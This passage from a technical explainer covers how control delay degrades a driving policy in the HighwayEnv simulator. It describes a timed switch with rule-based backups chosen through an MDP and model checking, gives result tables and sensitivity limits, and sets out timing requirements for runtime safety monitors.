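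Caution reduced performance more clearly in the team's grid-world test, where a robot collected treasure while a child chased it. Over 2,000 steps, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with three steps of delay, and the shield's interventions rose from an average of 91 to 122. Like the conservative agent of Lee and colleagues, this shield always allows for the longest delay.

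### How delay affected a driving policy

Su and colleagues' switch instead reacts to the delay itself. They first measured the harm that delay did to a policy they had trained without delay in the HighwayEnv simulator. In their real-time version of the simulator, traffic keeps moving between the policy's observation and its action.

The table shows the results for fixed delays. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their speed. Its 10th percentile is the value it fell below 10% of the time.

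| Fixed delay | Lane-departure probability | 10th-percentile time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.0001 | 28.0 s |
| 0.1 s | 0.0001 | 25.0 s |
| 0.15 s | 0.03 | 20.7 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.23 | 16.9 s |
| 0.3 s | 0.54 | 11.7 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.63 | 9.3 s |

Lane keeping hardly changed with delays of up to 0.1 seconds, then deteriorated very quickly. A delay of 0.2 seconds, a fifth of the policy's one-second control period, caused frequent lane departures.

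With random delays averaging 0.1 seconds, the lane-departure probability was 0.0063, about 60 times the probability with a fixed 0.1-second delay. With random delays averaging 0.3 seconds, it was 0.28, about half the probability with a fixed 0.3-second delay. This is probably because random delays with a short average still include some long ones, while those with a long average include many short ones. A test with a fixed delay equal to the average can therefore miss most of the danger from jitter.

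### From a timed automaton to a choice of settings

Su and colleagues describe the switch as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that measure real time. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The designer's chosen setting fixes a time threshold and one of two rule-based backup controllers.
2. The clock runs while the switch waits for an observation.
3. If the observation arrives before the threshold, the policy chooses the action.
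4. If it does not, the backup takes over. It waits for the observation and then chooses the action.
5. The backup stays in charge for a minimum number of actions and until an exit condition holds. The clock then restarts.

Combining two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, with two backups gave four settings. A switch can also change settings during a drive, or choose among them at random with fixed probabilities.

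To compare these options, the researchers convert the automaton into an MDP, which they use to choose the switch's settings, not to train the policy. The conversion keeps the designer's choices as actions but replaces each clock condition with a probability. For example, if delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2 seconds, a delay has a 61% chance (e^(−0.5)) of exceeding 0.1 seconds and a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of exceeding 0.2 seconds.

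The model has 20 such probabilities. The researchers calculated the delay probabilities from an approximately exponential distribution and estimated the others from simulated driving.

A model checker can then analyse four quantities: lane departure, low time to collision, short headway (the distance in time to the vehicle ahead) and the cost of the controllers. It can find the lowest possible value of one, or check whether some combination of settings meets limits on all four. For instance, it found that some combination could keep the probability of lane departure to at most 0.174 while meeting certain limits on the other three, but that none could meet a stricter set of limits that included 0.169 for lane departure.

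The paper introduces the convex query, which finds the best compromise between the four quantities. It minimises a penalty ℓ(x), where x lists their expected values, subject to any hard limits the designer has set on x. In the main example, the penalty was the average squared distance from the stricter limits, which no combination could meet.

The achievable values of x form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The algorithm repeatedly chooses new weights for the quantities and finds the best switch behaviour for those weights. Each result adds a corner to an approximation inside the polytope and a face to one that encloses it. The search stops when the best answers from the two approximations are close enough. The largest version of the switch model had 1.9 million states, and a query took 92 seconds on a graphics processor.

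### Results of the timed switch

The researchers put the resulting mixture of settings back into the simulator and tested it with random delays.

| Average delay | Lane departure, policy alone | Lane departure, with switch | Time to collision, policy alone | Time to collision, with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 0.006 | 0.041 | 17.6 s | 17.3 s |
| 0.15 s | 0.035 | 0.100 | 15.4 s | 19.4 s |
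| 0.20 s | 0.115 | 0.172 | 14.5 s | 23.7 s |
| 0.25 s | 0.192 | 0.268 | 13.4 s | 29.4 s |
| 0.30 s | 0.285 | 0.357 | 12.7 s | 37.7 s |

At an average delay of 0.3 seconds, the switch raised the 10th-percentile time to collision by 24.9 seconds, but it also raised the probability of lane departure from 0.28 to 0.36. Lane keeping got worse at every delay tested. At 0.1 seconds, departures became more than six times as likely and the time to collision fell slightly, and the only improvement was a longer headway.

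This result conflicts with the study's aims. Su and colleagues list lane keeping among the hard objectives, which the system must guarantee, and say the rule-based controllers exist to protect them. But the backups they built use only headway and time to collision. They acknowledge that these controllers make the car safer from front to back but less stable sideways.

In their model, no choice of settings could have solved the problem. At an average delay of 0.2 seconds, the lowest lane-departure probability any combination could reach was 0.164, compared with 0.115 for the policy alone. If the designer had set 0.115 as a hard limit, the query would have returned "infeasible", a useful warning that the backup needed to be better.

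The guarantee is also narrow, because a hard limit in a convex query applies to an average over the model's possible runs. The lane-departure figure is the expected share of steps that the car spends outside its lane, so a limit of 0.174 would allow the car to spend an average of 17.4% of steps there. Engineers who want a car never to cross a boundary need a different kind of guarantee, such as the one a shield gives within its game.

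The backups made about 90% of the decisions in the chosen mixture, since its average cost was 1.90 and each action cost 1 when the policy took it and 2 when a backup did. Even in the setting with the lowest average cost, the backups made 85% of the decisions. The test therefore mainly compared the policy with two cautious rule-based drivers. This reliance on the backups may also explain why the time to collision with the switch was longer than the 28 seconds the policy achieved without any delay. The study does not report average speed or the number of collisions, so the full benefits and drawbacks of this caution are unknown.

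### How far to trust the switch model

At an average delay of 0.2 seconds, the model predicted a lane-departure probability of 0.1720 for the chosen mixture, and the simulator gave 0.1722. The close match is encouraging, but the model's probabilities came largely from the same simulator.

To check what would happen if those probabilities were wrong, the researchers raised and lowered them by up to 15%, apparently one at a time, and repeated the query. The results spread out as the changes grew, but the median stayed close to the original answer for every quantity.

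Real errors could easily be larger. If the average of an exponentially distributed delay rises from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, the chance of exceeding 0.2 seconds rises from 37% to 51%, an increase of about 40%. A change in the computer's workload would also alter several probabilities at once, which the sensitivity test does not appear to cover.

The test cannot reveal errors in the model's structure either. In the published model, the chance of being out of the lane at each step depends on the chosen setting, but not on whether the car was out of its lane a moment ago. Delays are also independent between steps, whereas the WiFi delays that Wikman and colleagues recorded were clustered. The model therefore cannot represent a series of late actions that gradually carries the car across the lane.

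### Requirements for the monitor and the backup

A clock can detect a delay before the late observation arrives, but the backup in Su and colleagues' design waits for the same observation as the policy, so its first action may be just as late. A backup with its own sensor, or one that follows a plan stored before the delay began, could act sooner.

The monitor also needs its own guaranteed processor time. In the 2026 robot tests, Jäger and colleagues timed 81,749 of the monitor's checks. The average check took 0.028 milliseconds, but the slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times as long. This was still well within the 50-millisecond control period, but it would have been too slow for Nesti's pendulum. The team has not yet explained the difference and calls for a formal timing analysis.

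Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that some safety properties are hard to monitor because they depend on the future or on something the sensors cannot measure, and that others take too long to check while the machine is running. They recommend that perception software report its uncertainty, including an "unknown" result when data is missing, so that the monitor does not treat a guess as a fact.

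Road grip, for example, is hard to measure in advance. A car closing on another at 10 metres a second needs 10 metres to brake on a dry road, but 20 if ice halves its braking power. A monitor that switches to the backup controller at 15 metres, which is safe on the dry road, would then switch too late, even if its data is fresh and both controllers work as designed.
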